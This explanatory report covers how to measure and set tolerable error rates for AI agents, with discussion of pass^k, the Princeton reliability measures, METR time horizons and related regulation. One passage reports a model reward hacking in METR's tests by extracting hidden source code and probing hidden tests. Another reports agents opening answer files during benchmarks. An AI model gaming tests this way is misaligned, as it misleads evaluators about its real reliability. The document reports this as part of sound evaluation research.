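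An operator cannot copy the reasoning that links the number to the machine. Engineers check hardware against the target bands in IEC 61508 by calculating how often parts will fail at random, such as when a valve sticks or a circuit burns out. Manufacturers know these rates from years of use. Software fails because of mistakes in its design rather than wear, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. Under the standard, developers therefore follow stricter design and testing methods at each higher level instead of calculating a failure rate for the code. Aviation takes a similar approach. According to the European guidance, nobody can reliably tell how many errors remain in a program after testing, and developers have to show that they followed a more demanding process where the consequences of failure are worse.

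Neither approach fits a language model, because its errors don't come from random wear and no engineer wrote its behaviour line by line from a specification that someone else could check. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

The low failure rates also depend on failures being independent. If two aircraft channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and nothing makes them fail together, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Two copies of the same language model may make the same error when given the same misleading record, so their error rates can't safely be multiplied this way. An operator has to estimate an agent's error rate mainly by testing and monitoring it, and the amount of evidence needed grows quickly as the tolerable rate falls.

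### The break-even rule

The older industries began with accident records. A business is more likely to begin with money, and there is a simple rule for that. Let h be the human error rate, a the agent's error rate and L the loss from one error. The expected cost of a case is then:

with staff: staff cost + h × L

with the agent: agent cost + a × L

The agent is cheaper overall when the second line is smaller than the first. Writing s for the saving per case, which is the staff cost minus the agent cost, gives:

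(a − h) × L < s

or, equivalently, a < h + s ÷ L. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, reach the same threshold from the other direction when they compare an agent with a chat assistant. The agent's success rate must be at least the alternative's, plus the agent's extra cost divided by the expected cost of a failure. When the agent is cheaper, its extra cost is negative, and the success rate it needs falls below that of the alternative.

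Suppose the clinic saves $4 on each renewal and loses $50,000 on each serious error (both figures invented). Then s ÷ L is 0.8 per 10,000, and the agent breaks even at 2.8 serious errors per 10,000, or 14 a year. The clinic would save $200,000 a year and lose the same amount to the 4 serious errors the agent makes beyond what its staff make. The rule can therefore justify using an agent that is less reliable than the people it replaces, as long as it is cheap enough. If there are several classes of error, their combined extra losses must stay within the same $4 per renewal. A clinic that applied the rule separately to each of three classes could accept up to $12 in extra losses per renewal to save $4.

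This rule is reasonable for errors that the operator can correct and pay for. If redirecting a prescription from the wrong branch costs $40, the clinic could accept one more such error in every ten renewals before it lost money, though patients might complain before errors became that frequent. For serious errors, the rule has three weaknesses.

The rule counts every loss as a sum of money that savings elsewhere can offset, but savings on renewals cannot make up for a patient's death. Even when losses are purely financial, a good average helps only an organization that survives each loss. A $10 million error would close a payments firm with $5 million in capital before later savings could offset it.

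Heavy-tailed losses, where most errors cost little and a few cost a great deal, make the average loss hard to estimate. Pan and colleagues describe such losses as common with agents. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $100 each and one costs $50 million. The average loss is about $50,100. A company that has seen 100 errors has a 90% chance of having seen only $100 errors, in which case it would estimate the average loss at $100. With a saving of $4 per case, the rule would then let the agent's error rate exceed the staff's by 4 percentage points. With the true average, the margin is less than 0.01 percentage points. The company would overstate the margin by a factor of about 500, even with seemingly complete records and correct arithmetic.

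Some of the loss may also fall on people other than the operator. If insurance and unclaimed damages reduce the clinic's own share of each serious error to $5,000, the rule allows 10 serious errors per 10,000, or 50 a year. Patients would bear the other $45,000 each time, while the clinic kept the whole saving. Counting everyone's losses in L would fix this, as would making the operator pay them. Medicare tries the second approach when it takes back a review company's fee after a successful appeal.

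The rule also assumes that an agent's error causes the same loss as a person's. If it causes a greater loss, because the agent keeps applying an instruction it has misread until somebody notices, the comparison should be between a and h, each multiplied by its own loss per error.

### No worse, clearly better, or below a ceiling

Because of these weaknesses, many people want a limit for serious errors that does not depend on how much money the agent saves.

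One common proposal is that the agent should be no worse than the human it replaces. The clinic's limit would then be 2 serious errors per 10,000, or 10 a year. On this view, patients as a group are no less safe than before, and the savings are a benefit. Much of the argument comes from self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves argued for allowing such cars once they are even slightly safer than the average driver, because waiting would lead to more deaths. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human baseline, but a higher one. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as a careful and competent driver, which excludes the drunk and exhausted drivers who pull down the average.

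The clinic faces the same choice, since two errors per 10,000 might be the average for all its staff, while its most careful pharmacist makes half as many. It also needs to count staff and agent errors in the same way, which matters even more than whom it compares the agent with. If it audits every renewal the agent handles but learns of staff errors only when a patient complains, the staff will look far better than they are, and the clinic may reject an agent that would have harmed fewer people.

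Others want the agent to be clearly better than the human, and public opinion gives them some support. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) found that survey respondents in China wanted such vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Opinion doesn't prove that the demand is right, and Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) trace part of it to drivers who believe they are better than average. Firmer reasons for a margin are that the human rate is usually an estimate, an agent can repeat an error many times, and tests before release seldom match real work exactly. The invented clinic takes this approach when it sets the agent's limit at half the staff's rate. But these reasons don't show that half is the right fraction, and tightening the limit excludes some agents that would have been better than the staff.

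An absolute ceiling does not depend on the human error rate. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, takes a version of this approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as generally unacceptable, whatever the benefits, and expects operators to reduce lower risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A ceiling protects people where the existing human work is poor, because an agent that merely matched a dangerous clinic would meet the first standard but not this one.

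Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its other weaknesses, such as failing unpredictably, stop being a concern. They do not think that agents based on language models are on course to reach that accuracy. They allow more room for error where a person reviews the output.

The range exactly matches the per-demand bands for SIL 3 and SIL 4, so it is in line with what engineers ask of protective equipment. But Rabanser and colleagues offer it as a judgement, not derived from any particular harm. The error rates at its two ends also differ by a factor of 100. For the clinic, 99.9% means 50 errors a year and 99.999% means one every two years, a difference that could easily reverse a decision.

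The larger objection is that the claim doesn't separate errors by severity. If every error counts, the clinic's limits add up to 121 errors per 10,000 and fail even the 99.9% test, mostly because of prescriptions sent to the wrong branch. The pharmacies in the 2003 study would fail it too. If only serious errors count, 99.9% is too lax, because it would allow five times as many as the staff make now. The ceiling is usable only if it applies to a specific severity class. It should also count only errors that take effect, not those that the scaffold or a pharmacist stops first.

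Rabanser and colleagues give reasons why they might be wrong about the gap between agents' accuracy and reliability. Their measures involve some subjective choices, and high accuracy might make unpredictable failures tolerable. A straight line through their reliability scores would also reach 100% in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This is plausible, but they have not measured it.

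### What the law requires

Regulators have mostly left the tolerable error rate to the people who build and use the systems. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no figure. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Technical standards will explain how to comply, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the law, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

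As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes creditworthiness, recruitment, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects that companies can meanwhile put harmful systems into use without the full safeguards.

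Some of those systems may never come under the article. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A separate rule covers systems that public authorities use. It is unclear how this will work for agents, whose vendors may replace the underlying model several times a year.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reasonable assurance that a medical device is safe and effective or, for most devices, evidence that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks makers to report performance with confidence intervals and to check it in different groups of patients, but sets no minimum accuracy. US device law exempts some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the basis of its advice.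 An agent that renewed prescriptions with no clinician involved would probably not qualify for this exemption.

Regulators can set numerical error limits for a narrow, well-understood task. The FDA does this for certain continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear, and its rule treats low readings separately from high ones. More than 85% of readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the true value, and the maker must show this with 95% confidence. No reading that low may occur when the patient's glucose is above 180, an error that could lead someone to treat the wrong condition. These limits are much closer to the clinic's table of classes than to a single accuracy score.

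US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of models does not cover AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly with two other regulators on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and adds that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. Agents are still subject to supervision because banks' general duties to manage risk cover them, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out.

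In November the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the tiers also reflect reversibility and autonomy, but come with no mandatory scoring formula or fixed controls. The framework creates no new requirements, so it imposes no binding error rate.

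According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may define what an agent is allowed to do in testable terms and treat any action outside those limits as a failure, even if the result looks reasonable. The clinic could write its own limit the same way, as no more than 1 serious error per 10,000 renewals and no more than 5 a year on average. The limit would apply to one named version of the model and scaffold, and would count every error that reaches a pharmacy or leaves a patient without a needed drug.

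## Measuring reliability with repeated runs

Suppose two agents each score 90% on the same 100 tasks. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task. The steady agent always solves the same 90 tasks and always fails the other 10. Running each task once doesn't reveal this difference, but running each task eight times does. The erratic agent has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, while the steady agent succeeds in all eight on 90% of the tasks.

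These percentages are the agents' pass^8, where pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. The erratic agent does better on pass@k, which requires only one success, with a pass@8 of nearly 100% compared with 90% for the other agent.

Suppose both agents handle refunds. With the erratic agent, more than half of the customers who make the same request eight times will see it fail at least once, and nobody can predict when. Trying again usually works if someone notices the failure and it did no harm. Trying again never helps with the steady agent, but an operator who works out what the 10 failing tasks have in common can send such requests to a person and trust the agent with the rest. If nobody does, the agent will refuse the same customers every time.

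### Estimating pass^k

An operator doesn't know an agent's true chance of success on a task and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the standard estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If four of five runs succeed, there are 10 possible pairs, and both runs succeed in 6 of them, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this shortcut gives too high a result on average, because it counts the same run more than once as if it were a fresh attempt.

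Evaluators also have to do the calculation for each task before averaging the results. Raising the steady agent's overall score of 90% to the eighth power gives 43%, which would wrongly make that agent look like the erratic one.

Real agents can be a mixture of the two. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer work. Its pass@10 was about 78% and its pass^10 about 36%, so it solved roughly 36% of the tasks in all ten runs, 42% in some runs and 22% in none.

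### Why repeated runs differ

Repeated runs can differ because a language model normally picks each fragment of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for three smaller models and removed another source of variation in the computation. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. It stayed well below the single-run success rate for all three, so removing this randomness did not make the agents reliable.

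Small changes on the screen affected some agents' reliability. When the researchers changed only cosmetic details, pass^3 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's score also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote each task to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude's rose by about 6 points and that of another model, Kimi 2.5, by less than 3. The researchers took the clarifications from the script that graded the work, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent what the script checked for. That would be unfair in a contest between models, but an organisation that knows what it wants can tell its own agent.

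Kimi's pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 63.4% when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong and allowed up to five retries. It rose to 49.6% when the agent was told only that it had failed. These gains are harder to get in practice. The simulated user could see the grader's results, but a real customer may not know that a refund went to the wrong account, and a retry does not recover the money.

The researchers judged such changes with McNemar's test, which compares results on the same tasks before and after. It counts the tasks that became fully reliable (b) and those that stopped being so (c), and computes (b − c)² ÷ (b + c). A result above about 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If 30 tasks became reliable and 10 stopped being so, the result would be 10. The 10 tasks that stopped being reliable are also worth examining individually when updating an agent.

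### More runs or more tasks

Repeated runs can create false confidence. Someone who runs 20 tasks 20 times each has 400 results, but has still seen only 20 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty in an average score:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average run-to-run variance ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Running each task more times reduces only the error from run-to-run variation, while adding tasks also reduces the error from differences between tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average score was 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3. The usual 95% range is therefore about 34% to 63%, not 43% to 53%.

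Under the same assumptions, using the 400 runs to test 80 tasks five times each would reduce the expected standard error to about 3.8 points. Running 400 tasks once each would reduce it to 2.5 points but wouldn't measure consistency across runs. These estimates assume that the tasks are a fair sample of the work, and more runs can't correct for a test set that leaves out the difficult cases.

Milletarì and Kundu also compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement-learning post-training, on 507 simulated business tasks. In the banking scenario, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. Across all five scenarios, pass@20 barely changed while pass^k improved, which fits the view that this training mostly makes a model more dependable on tasks it could already solve. But the success rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks. Some of those drops are probably noise,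 but a bank switching to the new version would want to know which tasks were affected.

### The Princeton measures

Pass^k doesn't measure how well an agent handles a broken tool, whether it can predict its own errors, or how much damage its failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four dimensions, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Each measure is scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

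Consistency is about whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for businesses failed at this when it gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, then:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Five runs also overstate the consistency of an erratic agent. One that succeeds at random on half its attempts should score 0 but will average 0.2.

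The February 2026 preprint used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains the correction, which raises scores even where the agents' behavior did not change. The old scores equal the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed, so the 0.54 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which predates the correction, means that the runs agreed on 14 of 26 tasks.

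Three other measures of consistency compare the kinds of action the agent takes, their order, and the time and money it spends across runs. Order can matter even when the result is right. If an agent sometimes charges a card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps can leave a customer charged for something the shop doesn't have.

Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change:

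robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.85, the ratio of the second accuracy to the first. This ratio is less informative for very accurate agents. A fall from 99.9% to 99.0% scores 0.99, although the agent now makes ten times as many errors.

Predictability is about whether the agent's confidence is a useful warning. Two of its measures are calibration, which reinforcement learning tends to damage, and discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives a discrimination of 0.5. The Brier score combines the two:

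Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose two agents are each right on 70% of tasks. The first reports 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check, and it scores 0.79. The second reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, and it scores 0.97.

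Safety covers rule violations and the harm they cause. The safety score is 1 minus the risk. Risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations, as in the measure from Pan and colleagues. Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and only the worst violation in each task counts.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out so that good scores elsewhere cannot hide rare but severe failures. For example, an agent that permanently deletes a customer's records in one task out of 50 has a safety score of 0.98. If it scored 0.95 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its average.

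In the safety score, one deletion in 100 tasks still counts the same as four trivial errors, so an operator who sets a separate limit for each severity class also needs to count the errors in each class separately.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models in the preprint and 15 in the conference version, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 research questions and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, with renamed data fields and altered date formats, and with a 20% chance of a fault in each tool call. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o,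 an older OpenAI model, judged the violations from the records.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks, as Princeton reported them in November 2026.

| Dimension | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
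| Consistency | Similar time and cost | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Changed data formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Paraphrased instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Safety | Tasks with no violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Mildness of violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |

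Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways. The least accurate agent solved only 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency (0.80), mostly because it failed the same tasks run after run.

Recent models are much better calibrated, but their discrimination has not improved as much. The most accurate agent solved 80% of tasks, yet its discrimination was 0.54, barely better than chance. Its confidence would be almost no help to a manager deciding which cases a person should check.

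Most agents coped well with tool faults, but the test was milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent would therefore see an error in only about 2% of calls. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different search.

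Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on tau-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the dashboard, 10 of the 15 agents have a mildness score of 0.50 or lower, which means that when they broke a rule, the average severity was medium or worse. The scale is also lenient, because the formula counts a leak of personal data as medium severity even though the instructions to GPT-4o class it as high.

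The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Two OpenAI models illustrate this on the airline tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 60.3% of them, with an outcome consistency of 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The newer GPT-5.5 solved 79.5%, with a consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 broke a rule slightly more often (6.4% against 5.1%), but that difference means little with 26 tasks.

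The conclusion also depends on how the measures are scaled. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But almost every agent has a robustness score above 0.8, which leaves the overall score little room to rise. This problem doesn't affect the finding that some recent models are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, because that finding compares reliability scores only with each other.

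### Wrong answer keys and other weaknesses

Tau-bench's airline section had 50 tasks. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. If the key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly fails every time, and its justified confidence is counted as overconfidence. If correct work failed on all 24 faulty tasks, a perfect agent's pass^k would be 52% for every k.

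GPT-5.2, on its highest reasoning setting, solved 51.6% of the tasks in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 67.7% of the verified subset. Its calibration was 0.68 on the original tasks and 0.81 on the verified ones. The agent was the same, but an operator who saw only the original scores would have thought it much worse at judging its own work.

Faulty answer keys limit how much reliability any test can measure. If 1% of the answer keys wrongly reject correct work, even a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time. However, removing faulty tasks can make a test less realistic, because the ambiguous requests that make bad test questions also occur in real work.

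Before the final version, the Princeton team found that agents could inflate their GAIA scores by opening a file containing the answers, and that some went straight to websites that had copied the answers. The team blocked access to both. It also found that the agent had failed every task involving an Excel file because a software component was missing. Such a fault lowers accuracy but raises consistency, since the agent fails in the same way every time.

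The language models that helped run the tests may have introduced errors as well. Rabanser and colleagues have not yet checked GPT-4o's safety judgements against human ones. GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases, and some of them change how hard the task is. In one published example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a paraphrase, the task is to find the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital.

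The Princeton results also rest on only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each. Hardy and colleagues measured how consistent model rankings are across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 depending on the benchmark, so the Princeton models could rank differently with another scaffold. They also projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using more benchmarks this way helps someone comparing models in general, but not a hospital choosing an agent for one job.

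The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, but the agent's confidence may matter most to an operator with no reviewers and little to one whose staff check every case. The individual scores are therefore more useful than the total.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that these measures are useful because current agents are far from perfectly accurate, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the erratic agent and the steady one. They accept that the measures would be redundant for an agent that is always right, since it would also be consistent, robust and well calibrated.

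The dashboard's results partly support both sides. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so ranking agents by accuracy alone would have selected the same group. But two agents that each solved about 50% of tasks had outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67, and the most accurate agent had one of the two lowest scores for discrimination. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, and later models may be more accurate.

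The objection gets stronger for outcome consistency as accuracy rises. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time must score at least 0.996 on outcome consistency, whatever the pattern of its errors. It can still be fragile when conditions change, and its remaining errors can still be severe, because accuracy on a fixed test measures neither.

### A minimal protocol

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, because people can't list everything it will be asked to do or agree on what counts as a failure. An organisation that uses its agent for one job can specify much more about both. The following steps are a reasonable minimum, though the numbers in them are a matter of judgement.

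1. Fix the version of the model and the scaffold, and have the list of failures and the limit for each severity class ready.
2. Draw about 100 tasks at random from real past cases. Put unusual and dangerous cases in a separate set and report them separately, so that they don't distort the average.
3. Have two people work out the correct result for each task independently. After the test, recheck every task the agent always failed, since the key may be wrong, and a sample of those it always passed.
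4. Run each task five times in a test copy of the real system, with the settings the agent will have in use. Reset the copy after each run and make sure that the agent cannot reach the answers.
5. Report how many tasks the agent solved always, sometimes and never, along with pass^5. Calculate the margin of error from the number of tasks, not the number of runs. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 90%, it is at most about 6 percentage points either way.
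6. Run every task again with a real user's wording, then with a tool that fails and stays broken, then with changed data formats. Compare the number of errors as well as the ratio of accuracies.
7. Record the agent's confidence before anyone grades the work. Check whether the cases it was least sure of contain most of its errors.
8. Have a person read every run with a suspected serious error, and a random sample of the rest. Report each serious error by itself, outside any average.
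9. Repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change, and compare the results task by task.

This comes to 500 ordinary runs and 300 with altered conditions, not counting the set of dangerous cases. The test can show whether the agent is consistent and where it fails. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all five runs 59% of the time, so a clean result on any single task is weak evidence of reliability. Showing that serious errors are rarer than one in several thousand takes far more cases.

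## How errors add up over long tasks

If an agent has to complete 99.9% of its 100-step tasks, and every step must succeed, it needs a success rate of 99.999% on each step. When errors on different steps are independent, the chance of finishing is a product:

chance of completing the task = (chance of success on one step)^(number of steps)

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks, but at 99% per step it completes only about 37%. When errors are rare, the error rate per step is roughly the error rate for the whole task divided by the number of steps.

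### When the product rule breaks

The rule assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better. Suppose it gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs 90% of those errors before they matter. Then only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes 90% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. To complete 99.9% of them, it would have to repair 99.9% of its errors.

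Coding agents can often recover from a mistake because a failed test reveals it and the agent can rewrite the code. The product rule still applies to irreversible steps, such as sending an email. If 3 of the 100 steps are irreversible and the agent repairs every other error, it must succeed about 99.97% of the time on each of those three to complete 99.9% of its tasks.

The rule also assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster. Suppose 1% of customer records are corrupt, and the agent fails every step on those records and no steps on the others. Its success rate per step is 99%, and it also completes 99% of its tasks. An early mistake can also lead to later ones. The success rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how many tasks an agent will complete.

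### How METR fits a time horizon

The steps in a real job are often hard to define or count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

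METR described the calculation in a March 2026 analysis of its own assumptions. The suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none took a person longer than 30 hours. METR took the geometric mean of the times of people who completed a task, or a researcher's estimate where there were none. Each model typically attempted each task eight times. METR then fitted this curve to each model's results:

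chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

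In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. These figures are no longer current, because METR has since published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new round includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design an evaluation for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful.

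A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would therefore be far more reliable than its horizon suggests for an operator whose work resembles the first group, and useless for one whose work resembles the second.

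### How far the figure can move

The fitted horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. The larger suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and only 5 of them had measured human times. For Opus 4.6, leaving out the tasks whose text is public reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them.

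An agent that stopped making careless errors on short tasks could also appear to get worse on METR's headline measure, the 50% time horizon, even though a high-stakes operator would welcome the change. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. In the real data, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length.

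METR (2026) met a different problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. This is reward hacking during a test, and the horizon depends on how the evaluator scores it:

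| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. For high-stakes work, counting cheating as failure is the most sensible choice, because an operator would not accept a payment agent that reached the right balance by altering the ledger. Even with that choice, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end.

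### A constant chance of failing

An operator who needs 99% or 99.9% reliability can't use a 50% horizon directly, and several researchers have tried to convert it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest conversion. He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. If that chance is a constant λ per minute of human time, success declines exponentially with the length t of the task:

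chance of success = e^(−λt)

Setting this to 0.5 shows that the 50% horizon is ln(2) ÷ λ, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Setting it to p and dividing the two results gives:

horizon at p = (ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)) × the 50% horizon

The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to 14 minutes, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks that take up to 1.4 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's correctly.

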